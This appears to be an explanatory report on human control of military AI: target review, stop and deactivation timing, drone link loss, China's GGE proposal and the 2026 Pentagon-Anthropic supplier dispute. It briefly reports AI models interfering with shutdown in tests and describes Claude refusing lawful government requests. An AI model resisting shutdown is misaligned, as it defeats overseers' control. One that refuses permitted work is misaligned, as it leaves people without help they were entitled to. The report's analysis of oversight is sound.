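On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg disclosed the revised targeting doctrine, which envisions AI initiating actions while people monitor. According to NDTV's account of the Bloomberg report, this vision appears in a new chapter on the future of targeting, which treats people initiating actions as current practice. The doctrine says that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. An appendix warns that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking", and commanders remain responsible for complying with the law.

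When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This could be consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing the present, while the chapter describes the future. It could also be consistent if AI might initiate only lesser actions, such as sending a drone for a closer look, and leave strikes to people. If AI could one day start a strike that a monitor had to notice and stop, the official's statement would be true only if the Pentagon did not count that strike as a critical decision. The public cannot check how the doctrine uses these terms because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

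### What would make approval a real decision

An officer decides about a target only if she could have had good reason to answer differently, so she needs to see evidence that could change her answer. This includes the picture, its date, the other sources, and some indication of whether those sources are independent. Five reports that a building is a barracks count as one if all five copied the same old database. A label and a score are not enough, since both come from the software she is supposed to check.

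A reviewer also needs time to use the evidence, and how much depends on the target. A bridge does not move, so approving a strike on it in 20 seconds is seldom justified. A launcher may fire and drive off within minutes, and people may die while the reviewer looks for a second source. Critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A headquarters can respond by adding reviewers or by capping the number of proposals each one receives. A cap means missing some real targets, and commanders should make that choice openly instead of letting reviews get shorter.

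Officers must be able to refuse a recommended target in practice as well as in the manual. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written justification to a colonel, they will approve doubtful targets. A refusal must also stay in force, because software that rescans its data every few minutes may propose the same building again under a new number, and a different officer on the next shift may approve it.

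Records of refusals would let outsiders test whether human review catches the software's errors. Inspectors would need to compare the refusal rate with the error rate found in testing, because a low refusal rate may only mean that the software is accurate. In the brigade's example, 39 of the 75 flagged vehicles are not launchers. If an officer reviewed the whole list and refused only four, she approved at least 35 vehicles that are not launchers. The same test would apply to Lavender. If the system was wrong in 10% of cases and officers refused 1% of its targets, they approved most of its errors.

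A US Senate committee's draft would require systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and would create a repository for failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Data on selected targets would help explain a bad strike, but inspectors would also need records of rejected proposals to calculate a refusal rate. Armies can act before legislation passes. An article on command responsibility in The Cove ends with five draft procedures that units could adapt before formal doctrine arrives.

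### Override and deactivation after the list has gone out

An officer can easily override the software while a proposed target is still on her screen, because she only has to reject it. Once she has approved it, the target's coordinates may be in a pilot's orders, an artillery computer and an ally's database, and reversing the approval means finding every copy.

Deactivation is even less complete. Suppose a faulty update on Monday makes the software mistake grain lorries for launchers, and engineers discover the fault on Wednesday and switch the function off. The function will produce no new errors, but the 300 targets it proposed in the meantime will stay on the list and look exactly like the others. Crews may attack them on Thursday unless someone recalls the aircraft.

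Governing this kind of system therefore requires something like a product recall. Each target would need a tag recording the time and the software version and data used to recommend it, and the tag would have to follow the target between programs and headquarters. When engineers found a fault, staff could suspend every target that depended on the faulty software, warn the units assigned to strike them, and reinstate a target only after checking it against evidence the fault had not affected. A telephone call to the right officer will not be enough on a platform with more than 50,000 users. NATO's principle allows for such a recall because its list of remedies is not exhaustive.

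The duty under IHL to cancel a mistaken attack is a reason to carry out the recall quickly, since commanders who know the software is faulty should suspect every target it proposed. If nobody can tell which targets the software proposed, a careful commander would have to suspend the whole list, including the launchers that are still shelling the town.

The platform that proposes targets may also hold the map of friendly troops and the list of hospitals that nobody may attack. A headquarters that lost both by switching off the whole platform would be more dangerous to civilians than one with a faulty target ranking, so designers should make it possible to turn off target proposals while leaving the rest running. Staff also need enough practice at building a target list without the software to carry on when it is unavailable.

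## Whether an operator can stop a system in time

A headquarters that finds a fault in its targeting software may have hours to withdraw targets from its list. Once a weapon is in the air, an operator may have only minutes or seconds to stop it, and may be unable to reach it at all.

### The means of stopping a weapon

The means of stopping a weapon range from refusing a launch to switching off the whole system. They differ in what they require.

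| Means | Communications | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto before launch | A link from the console to the launcher or waiting drone | The proposed target, and evidence that could cast doubt on it | The operator on duty must be free to refuse |
| Abort in flight | A link to the munition for as long as it can still turn away | A current view of the target and its surroundings | Whoever sees the danger must be free to act at once |
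| Recall | A link for long enough to send the order | The drone's position, its fuel and a safe route home | Usually the commander, because the mission ends |
| Expiry by time or area | None | An accurate clock and position on board | The commander sets the limits before launch |
| Self-destruct | None for a timer, a link for a command | What lies beneath the weapon | The commander in advance, or someone who may sacrifice the weapon |
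| Switching off a function | Access to every copy of the software | Which function is faulty and what depends on it | The officer responsible for the system |
| Switching off the whole system | Access to the main controls | What protection will disappear with it | The commander who bears the risk |

A veto is the most dependable of these, because the weapon has not left yet. On a ship, the signal can travel by cable, which an enemy cannot jam by radio.

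An operator can abort a munition in flight only if it can receive commands. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a Patriot missile flies towards a calculated interception point, crews on the ground can change its course by radioing new sensor readings, and the missile's own radar tracks the target at the end. A link like this could also carry an order to abort. The Army board evidently thought an officer could have aborted the missile that hit the F/A-18, since it faulted him for not doing so.

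At the GGE's final session, according to the UN's transcript, Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. It added that an autonomous weapon's onboard software could still abort at any point. Software reacts faster than a person and needs no communications link, but it cannot turn a munition half a second from impact. It also aborts only for dangers it can detect, and if it has mistaken a harvester for a launcher, it is unlikely to detect the error.

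### The time condition

An operator can prevent harm only if the whole process of stopping the weapon fits into the time available:

time to detect the fault + understand it + decide + transmit the command + let it take effect < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose a loitering munition takes 20 seconds to dive onto a launcher, and a bus stops beside the launcher just as the dive begins. The video reaches the operator two seconds late, and she notices the bus five seconds after that. She takes four seconds to work out that the bus is within range of the blast and three to decide what to do. Her command to abort takes two seconds to arrive, and the munition needs five to pull out of the dive. Stopping the attack would therefore take 21 seconds, so the munition hits the launcher before it can pull out.

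Nobody in this example was careless, but better engineering could have saved the passengers. Cutting the delay to half a second in each direction would reduce the total to 18 seconds. Requiring the operator to telephone a superior first would make it impossible to save them, however fast the network was.

### A missile 15 kilometres away

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away and heading straight for the ship. The missile will hit in 50 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 17 seconds if it flies at 900 metres per second.

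The crew cannot spend all of that time thinking. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least 1.5 km away to avoid the wreckage, and its interceptor needs two seconds to cover that distance. These figures and those below are invented.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until impact | 50 s | 17 s |
| Time until the missile is 1.5 km away | 45 s | 15 s |
| Radar tracking and classification | −4 s | −4 s |
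| Transmitting the order and launching | −1 s | −1 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −2 s | −2 s |
| Time left for a person | 38 s | 8 s |

A well-trained officer can check the object's height and speed, ask it to identify itself and consult a colleague in 38 seconds, but in eight she can do little more than react to the display. If the crew want to reserve ten seconds for a second shot, she has 28 seconds for the slower missile and none for the faster one. Singapore had such cases in mind when it told the GGE that a person could not intervene meaningfully in air defence.

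Even 38 seconds may not be enough for an operator to judge well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but too little information to decide well.

The table also applies only if the ship waits until the last safe moment to fire. A system in automatic mode might fire as soon as it had classified the object, about five seconds after detection, even if the missile was slow. The officer would then have almost no time to veto the shot unless designers had built in a delay. But a delay would leave less time to fire again if the first shot missed.

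If the officer has not decided by the deadline, the ship fires in automatic mode and holds fire in semi-automatic mode. Firing is fatal if the object is an airliner, and holding fire may be fatal for the crew if it is a missile. Whoever chose the mode, perhaps hours earlier, therefore made part of the decision.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, which catalogues 28 air-defence systems, argues that their use has gradually made a reduced role for operators seem acceptable and "appropriate". The short time available to respond to a fast missile supports a reduced role, but not against every slower object that the system can track.

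### One operator and many drones

An operator who supervises several weapons has to divide her time between them. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can handle, which they called "fan-out". It uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. (Olsen and Goodrich speak of interaction "effort", because most of the work is mental, but they relate it closely to time.)

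Each robot takes up a share of the operator's time equal to its interaction time divided by the sum of both times. The number she can handle is one divided by that share, which simplifies to:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly safely by itself for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 120 ÷ 20 + 1, or seven. The operator spends 20 seconds on each drone in turn and comes back to the first after it has been alone for 120 seconds.

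Seven is optimistic. Olsen and Goodrich warned that interaction effort grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. If it rises from 20 seconds to 30, the fan-out falls to five. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. Over a busy town it might be 40 seconds instead of 120, and with 20 seconds of attention for each drone, the operator could handle only three. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) developed a more accurate model because the usual ones tend to overestimate fan-out. One reason for the overestimates is that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator believes it can.

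The measure also needs adjusting for weapons. Olsen and Goodrich illustrated it with a robot that crosses a field of trees and rocks and waits when it meets an obstacle. Neglecting that robot wastes time, but a neglected faulty weapon may kill someone. A drone diving quickly and accurately at a bus would score well on speed towards its goal, so for a weapon, neglect time should mean the time before it could do irreversible harm.

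The estimate fails when several drones malfunction at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, predicted how multi-robot teams would perform "under certain independence assumptions". Those assumptions don't hold for the brigade's drones, because they run the same software, fly through the same jamming and encounter the same decoys. If a faulty update causes all seven drones to attack buses, each due to strike in 70 seconds, and the operator needs 20 seconds to stop each one, she can stop only three before the other four strike.

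If the seven drones reported their own faults, the operator would not have to look for them, but she would still have to handle seven simultaneous alarms one at a time. A single command that stops all seven drones would work better. It would also stop any attacks that were going correctly, but an operator who finds the same fault in two drones has good reason to distrust the other five.

Ukraine has a strong incentive to have each operator run more drones. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, citing Business Insider, reports that Ukraine sees autonomy as a way for its smaller forces to confront Russia's, because each operator would make fewer decisions and could perhaps control several systems at once.

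### Why drones in Ukraine lose their links

Russian jamming cuts the video and command links between Ukrainian drones and their operators and disrupts satellite navigation. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a "target lock", according to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which also draws on Business Insider. The operator marks a target on the video, and the software keeps following it for the last seconds of the flight, with or without a link.

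Some links fail because of the drone's design. The Hornet strike drone communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive or sharp turn can make the antenna lose the satellites. The operator may then lose contact during the attack, even without enemy jamming.

Under the description agreed in Geneva, a drone with target lock is not an autonomous weapon if a person chose the specific target. But nobody can call the drone off if the link to its operator is down, so rules on who selects the target do not ensure that anyone can stop it.

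The danger grows the longer a drone is out of contact. Reuters' *On the ground with Ukraine's drone forces targeting Russia's battlefield rear* (2026) describes soldiers using a laptop to program each drone with a target, then launching the drones at depots, bases and air-defence systems dozens of kilometres away. Ukraine says that in its June 2025 Spider's Web operation, some drones that lost their signal used AI to follow a planned route to Russian air bases, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. A parked bomber suits this method better than most targets, because it is a military objective by nature and few civilians are likely to be near it.

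An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a further step, in which an operator guides a drone to an area and it then searches for the target by itself. He warned that a drone sent 200 km on its own could go wrong along the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. At 150 km an hour, that flight would take 80 minutes, so a commander's knowledge of the target area could be badly out of date by the time the drone arrived.

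These accounts come mostly from Ukrainian soldiers, officials and companies. They are good evidence of why links fail but much weaker evidence of how accurately the software works. Outsiders may not know whether anyone was supervising a particular drone. Heller (2023) found it unclear whether the Lancet and Punisher drones had ever operated fully autonomously, because a person normally supervises both.

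Jamming can also cause the malfunction that an operator needs to stop. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, false signals and degraded communications among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. A stop control that works on a test range without interference may therefore fail in the conditions that cause the weapon to malfunction.

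### What a weapon should do after losing its link

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when its link to the operator fails, and each of the main options protects against one danger but creates another.

| Default | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | The enemy cannot save the target by jamming | Nobody can react if civilians arrive |
| Abort | The weapon does not strike without supervision | A cheap jammer can protect the target |
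| Loiter | The link may come back | The weapon runs out of fuel or the enemy shoots it down |
| Self-destruct | No live weapon remains for someone to capture or step on | Debris may fall on people |

No default action is safest everywhere. A drone that destroys itself over the open sea is unlikely to hurt anyone, but over a market it may kill people who were never near its target. If the drone loiters instead, it still needs another default for when its fuel runs low.

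The best default can also change during a single flight. The brigade's munition cannot pull out of its dive in the last five seconds. If the link fails earlier, the munition could climb away and circle for four minutes. If the link has still not returned, it could fly to an empty field that the commander chose before launch and destroy itself there. Under Directive 3000.09, an American munition could circle only within its commander's limits of time and area.

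This sequence would protect the bus better than continuing the attack, but it would make jamming an effective defence for the launcher, and the town would then suffer more rocket fire. Commanders who often lose their links will argue for letting the weapon continue. Their case is strong if a person chose the target moments earlier and only seconds remain, but much weaker if the weapon has another hour to fly.

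### When switching off is dangerous

Turning a weapon off is not always safe. Suppose four missiles are less than 90 seconds from a ship, and an officer realises that the ship's defence system has also classified an airliner as a missile. If she switches off the whole system and it takes 90 seconds to restart, all four missiles will reach the ship before the system is working again.

Switching off a ship's air-defence system may not save an airliner it has fired on. If an interceptor like Patriot's is already in flight and relies on readings from the ship, a shutdown could leave the missile heading for the last point it received, and the crew would be unable to command it to abort.

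A narrower intervention is safer than switching off the whole system. The officer could reject the one mistaken track, stop the system from firing into the airliner's corridor, or switch to a mode in which every shot needs approval. Rejecting a track doesn't weaken the ship's defenses if the object really is an airliner, so the operator should be free to do it alone. Switching off the whole system exposes everyone on board, which is a good reason to reserve that decision for the captain, provided someone can reach the captain in time.

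A stop control also gives the enemy something to attack. An adversary who steals the deactivation code, or feeds the system signals that make it look faulty, can disarm a ship without firing. Designers can require operators to prove their identity before the command takes effect, but each check adds seconds to the time needed to stop the system.

The control should also not depend on the software it is meant to stop. Some recent AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests.

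### China's test of termination

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the GGE, lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. One is "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can end the operation once it has started. The other four are that the weapon has a lethal payload, operates without human intervention throughout its task, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to expand its capabilities beyond what people expect. China suggested that states could prohibit weapons with all five characteristics, following the example of the protocol on blinding lasers.

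The word "all" makes the prohibition very narrow. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out that the criteria are cumulative, so the prohibition does not cover a weapon that lacks even one of them. A drone that nobody could stop would be lawful under this test if it attacked only rocket launchers, because it would not be killing indiscriminately. Indiscriminate weapons are already unlawful under IHL, so the test would prohibit little that the law now allows.

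Chinese delegates do not regard the definition as narrow. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who interviewed them and reported that the delegates expected rapid technological advances to produce weapons with no human involvement before long. Even if the delegates are right, a ban based on this definition would not cover an unstoppable drone that could not learn.

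China's description of an acceptable weapon is far stricter. Such a weapon is always under human control and "can be suspended by human beings at any time". Read literally, this would exclude every munition that has passed its point of no return, including many ordinary homing missiles. A weapon that can distinguish its targets but cannot be stopped seems to fit neither category. China leaves the specific measures for acceptable weapons to each country.

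By September 2026, China was asking for weaker requirements. It told the GGE that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose contact, and proposed that designers include deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". It also found limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive and wanted to keep only the limit on target types. Firm limits on time and area matter more when the stop control is optional, so removing them as well would leave little to contain a weapon that went wrong.

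### Whether limits set in advance can replace a stop control

Israel asked the GGE to treat measures that people take before using a weapon as relevant to control. In another UN transcript, Türkiye said that the text allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. Self-protection could be a large exception if it lets a weapon fire at whatever seems to threaten it.

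Others want live intervention as well. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep both operational limits and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The "and/or" in the draft's deactivation clause had allowed an automatic mechanism instead. The ICRC's working paper insisted that the draft keep the current level of detail in its measures of control. According to the UN's transcript, the ICRC's delegate told the GGE that the measures on limits and deactivation require users to be *able* to take these steps, but not necessarily to take them.

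Limits set in advance do not depend on a radio link or on anyone's reaction time, and they apply to seven drones as easily as to one. But they cannot deal with unforeseen dangers. They can also fail, for example if false navigation signals cause a drone's software to place the drone inside the valley after it has left.

How well a check beforehand can replace a stop control depends largely on how long the weapon operates on its own. Suppose civilian vehicles stop at random beside the launchers a drone is sent to attack, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one arrives is about 63% during a two-hour search, 12% during a 15-minute search and 0.3% during a 20-second dive. A check immediately before the dive is therefore almost as good as a perfect stop control, but the commander's check before a two-hour search is a poor substitute for someone who can call the drone off.

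The calculation fails if arrivals are not random. When rockets begin to fall, families may flee along the same road at once, and the chance of a bus arriving during the dive would then be much higher than 0.3%.

Limits set in advance can replace live intervention in a single engagement that is very short or takes place where civilians are very unlikely to appear, but they should not replace it for the system as a whole. A ship's crew may be unable to veto the first shot at a fast missile, but they can still change the system's mode before the next shot. Even if nobody could have stopped a drone from hitting a harvester, engineers can then switch off the recognition software across the fleet.

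Inspectors could test whether an operator can stop a weapon in time if every project had to state the longest period during which nobody can stop it, and show what limits the harm it could do in that period. The period might be ten seconds for a drone with target lock, and 80 minutes for one that flies 200 km on its own. Neither NATO's governability principle nor the December 2025 draft from Geneva requires that figure.

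## Whether a supplier may limit or withdraw a military AI system

The person with the authority to stop a military AI system may not be in the armed forces. Suppose the company that built the brigade's recognition software discovers that the latest version mistakes harvesters for launchers. If its engineers could switch the function off remotely in every army that uses it, they would prevent some wrongful strikes. But they might also take it away from a brigade that is hunting the launchers shelling a town, and they can't see the battle and don't answer to the brigade's commander.

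An operator, commander, government, ally or supplier might be able to limit or withdraw a military AI system, and NATO's governability principle does not specify which of them should. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the company's Claude language models led American courts to consider the supplier's role.

### Four ways to limit a system

A supplier can limit a system in at least four ways, with very different effects. The last column describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, and is based mainly on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

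| Limit | Effect on the user | Position with Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Usage term | A forbidden use breaks the contract, but the software still works | Two uses forbidden |
| Refusal | The model declines a request because of its training | Possible |
| Withheld update | The old version keeps running and gradually falls behind | Possible, since Anthropic trains every new version |
| Remote shutdown | The system stops at once | Impossible, on evidence the government did not rebut |

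Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or technically enforce its own usage terms, so it might never have found out if an officer had broken them.

A model's refusal can disrupt an operation even if nobody at the company decided anything that day. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion column, reports that the appellate record describes Claude refusing government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The California judge, Rita Lin, attributed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, to its use of the commercial version. A specially trained version should refuse less often, but an analyst who urgently needs a summary of an intercepted plan for a rocket attack still can't be certain that the model will provide one.

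### From a contract dispute to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the Pentagon's usage terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these two limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

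On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential to national security.

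Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely and reliably. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase them out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with the company. He signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received them on 4 March. That day the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

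The claim that Anthropic wanted a veto rests largely on two episodes. Michael said the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the proposal was unworkable for any decision that must be made in seconds. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

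The other episode concerned the American operation of 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the ban that he had no objection to that use. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was more damaging, because Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms.

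### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the two designations rested on different laws. Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

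The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risks of updates, and government lawyers eventually argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version. A poisoned update is more plausible than a remote shutdown, but the department and its cloud providers test each version before they approve it. Judge Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why these tests would not be enough.

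The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute it applied covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is required. Anthropic had said it had no kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

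This reasoning could apply to almost any language model, since every developer trains its models to do some things and avoid others. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read "manipulate" as requiring deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

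The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the ruling that allows this does not bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Judge Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

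On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request was known by late November.

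The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon may label a company a security risk for insisting on its terms. But neither court held that a supplier must permit every lawful use, or that the Pentagon must buy a product with restrictions. Judge Lin expressly left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. His January order suggests that any developer signing a new contract afterward had to allow any lawful use. Under such a term, the developer relies on the law and the department's own policy to rule out the uses Anthropic prohibited by contract.

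OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was not a neutral judge, because his company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer. If the layer is a technical filter, it could interfere with an operation more than Anthropic's usage terms could, because a filter, unlike a contract, can block a request.

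Accepting the Pentagon's terms also does not remove the risk that a model will refuse lawful requests. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so a rival's model might refuse a lawful request that its developer had promised to allow. The department can reduce that risk by testing models on realistic military tasks, whatever the contract permits.

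Some OpenAI and Google employees signed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The presidential memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09 also tried to settle whether a supplier may limit or withdraw an AI system. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) quotes the memorandum's requirement that contracts ensure no company or adversary has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. The rule targets interference without federal knowledge and approval. If it also prohibited changes the government had accepted, suppliers could not deliver new versions.

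It clearly prohibits a supplier from shutting a system down remotely. It does not obviously prohibit a usage term that the supplier can't enforce technically, or withholding an update, since the old version works as well as before. Refusals are harder to classify, because if training a model to decline some requests counts as a capability to "prevent use", every supplier would have to train its military models to accept any lawful request.

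A separate clause directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies may terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which does not require a breach. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum as an attempt to prevent other companies from doing what Anthropic did. One refusal in one negotiation would hardly be a repeated pattern, but the clause may deter a supplier that depends on government work.

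Removing the supplier's control makes the government's own limits more important. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the memorandum replaced a Biden-era policy whose accompanying framework prohibited certain uses and set minimum practices for managing risk. The new memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance but has no comparable framework.

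### The case for military authority

The Pentagon's best argument is that people under democratic control should make military decisions. Voters choose the president, Congress oversees the defence secretary, and courts-martial can try officers who break the law. A company's chief executive isn't accountable to any of them for a military decision. If companies could decide which lawful operations their products support, a change in a company's ownership could alter what an army is able to do. The argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's limits were wise, since another company might impose foolish ones.

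A separate argument against supplier limits is that they could make military AI less reliable in combat. A headquarters might use models from five suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses. An officer planning an attack would have to know which model had contributed to each step and whether its supplier allowed that use. If a model refused a request, troops might die while she looked for the answer elsewhere. A single standard, that the use must be lawful, is easier to teach and follow.

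Both arguments support refusing to buy a restricted product, but they give much less support to punishing the company that offers one. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The majority in Washington answered that the department needed a clean break, because checking every use of Claude by every prime contractor would be slow and uncertain. That reasoning justifies removing Claude from military work more than it justifies Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business.

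Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's terms, which forbade these uses, would have restricted it little at the time. But a department can change its policy on its own, as the targeting doctrine it revised in April suggests, whereas it needs the supplier's consent to change a contract term. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would decide on future uses.

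### The case for the developer

Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows things about its model that a customer does not. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic believed that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare.

NATO's governability principle refers to intended functions, which supports a developer that limits how its system is used. If the developer says that it neither built nor tested a language model to select targets without supervision, an ally that uses the model that way would struggle to claim that it follows the principle. In that case, a usage term prohibiting such use is a safety limit, like the maximum load on a crane.

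Responsibility for foreseeable misuse is also a reason to let a supplier limit or withdraw its system. A company that knows its model confuses harvesters with launchers, and still sells it for unsupervised strikes, shares the blame for the resulting deaths. A contract in which the customer accepts all lawful uses doesn't excuse the company.

But a developer could meet much of that responsibility by disclosing the model's test results and warning against the use, without keeping a right to forbid it. Anthropic also could not see how the department used Claude, so it knew much less about the missions than about the model. And its argument from expertise is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, where its main worry was that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address. That may be true, but legislators are better placed than a software company to update the law.

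A contract could ensure that the supplier's knowledge of a model reaches someone who can act on it, without letting the supplier shut the model off. The supplier would state which uses it had tested and what error rates it had found. The department could go beyond those uses only after testing the model for the new use and recording who had accepted the risk. The supplier would have to report any serious fault at once, and a named officer with authority to deactivate the AI function would have to respond.

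### Allies who buy from abroad

An ally that buys an American model depends on both the company and the US government. Hegseth's directive of 27 February barred any contractor, supplier or partner of the American military from doing business with Anthropic. A European firm that sold equipment to both the Pentagon and its own army might therefore have had to stop using Claude in its work for both, even if its own government was satisfied with the model. Judge Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to order such a boycott, but the episode shows that an ally could suddenly lose access for reasons unrelated to the software.

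An ally that copied the American memorandum's rule on suppliers would not solve this problem, because a contract clause that binds a company can't prevent the company's own government from ordering it to stop deliveries. An ally is safer if it runs a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, as the Pentagon's arrangement with Claude illustrates. Nobody abroad could then switch the model off, though the supplier or its government could still withhold the next version. The ally would also need its own engineers to investigate and repair faults.
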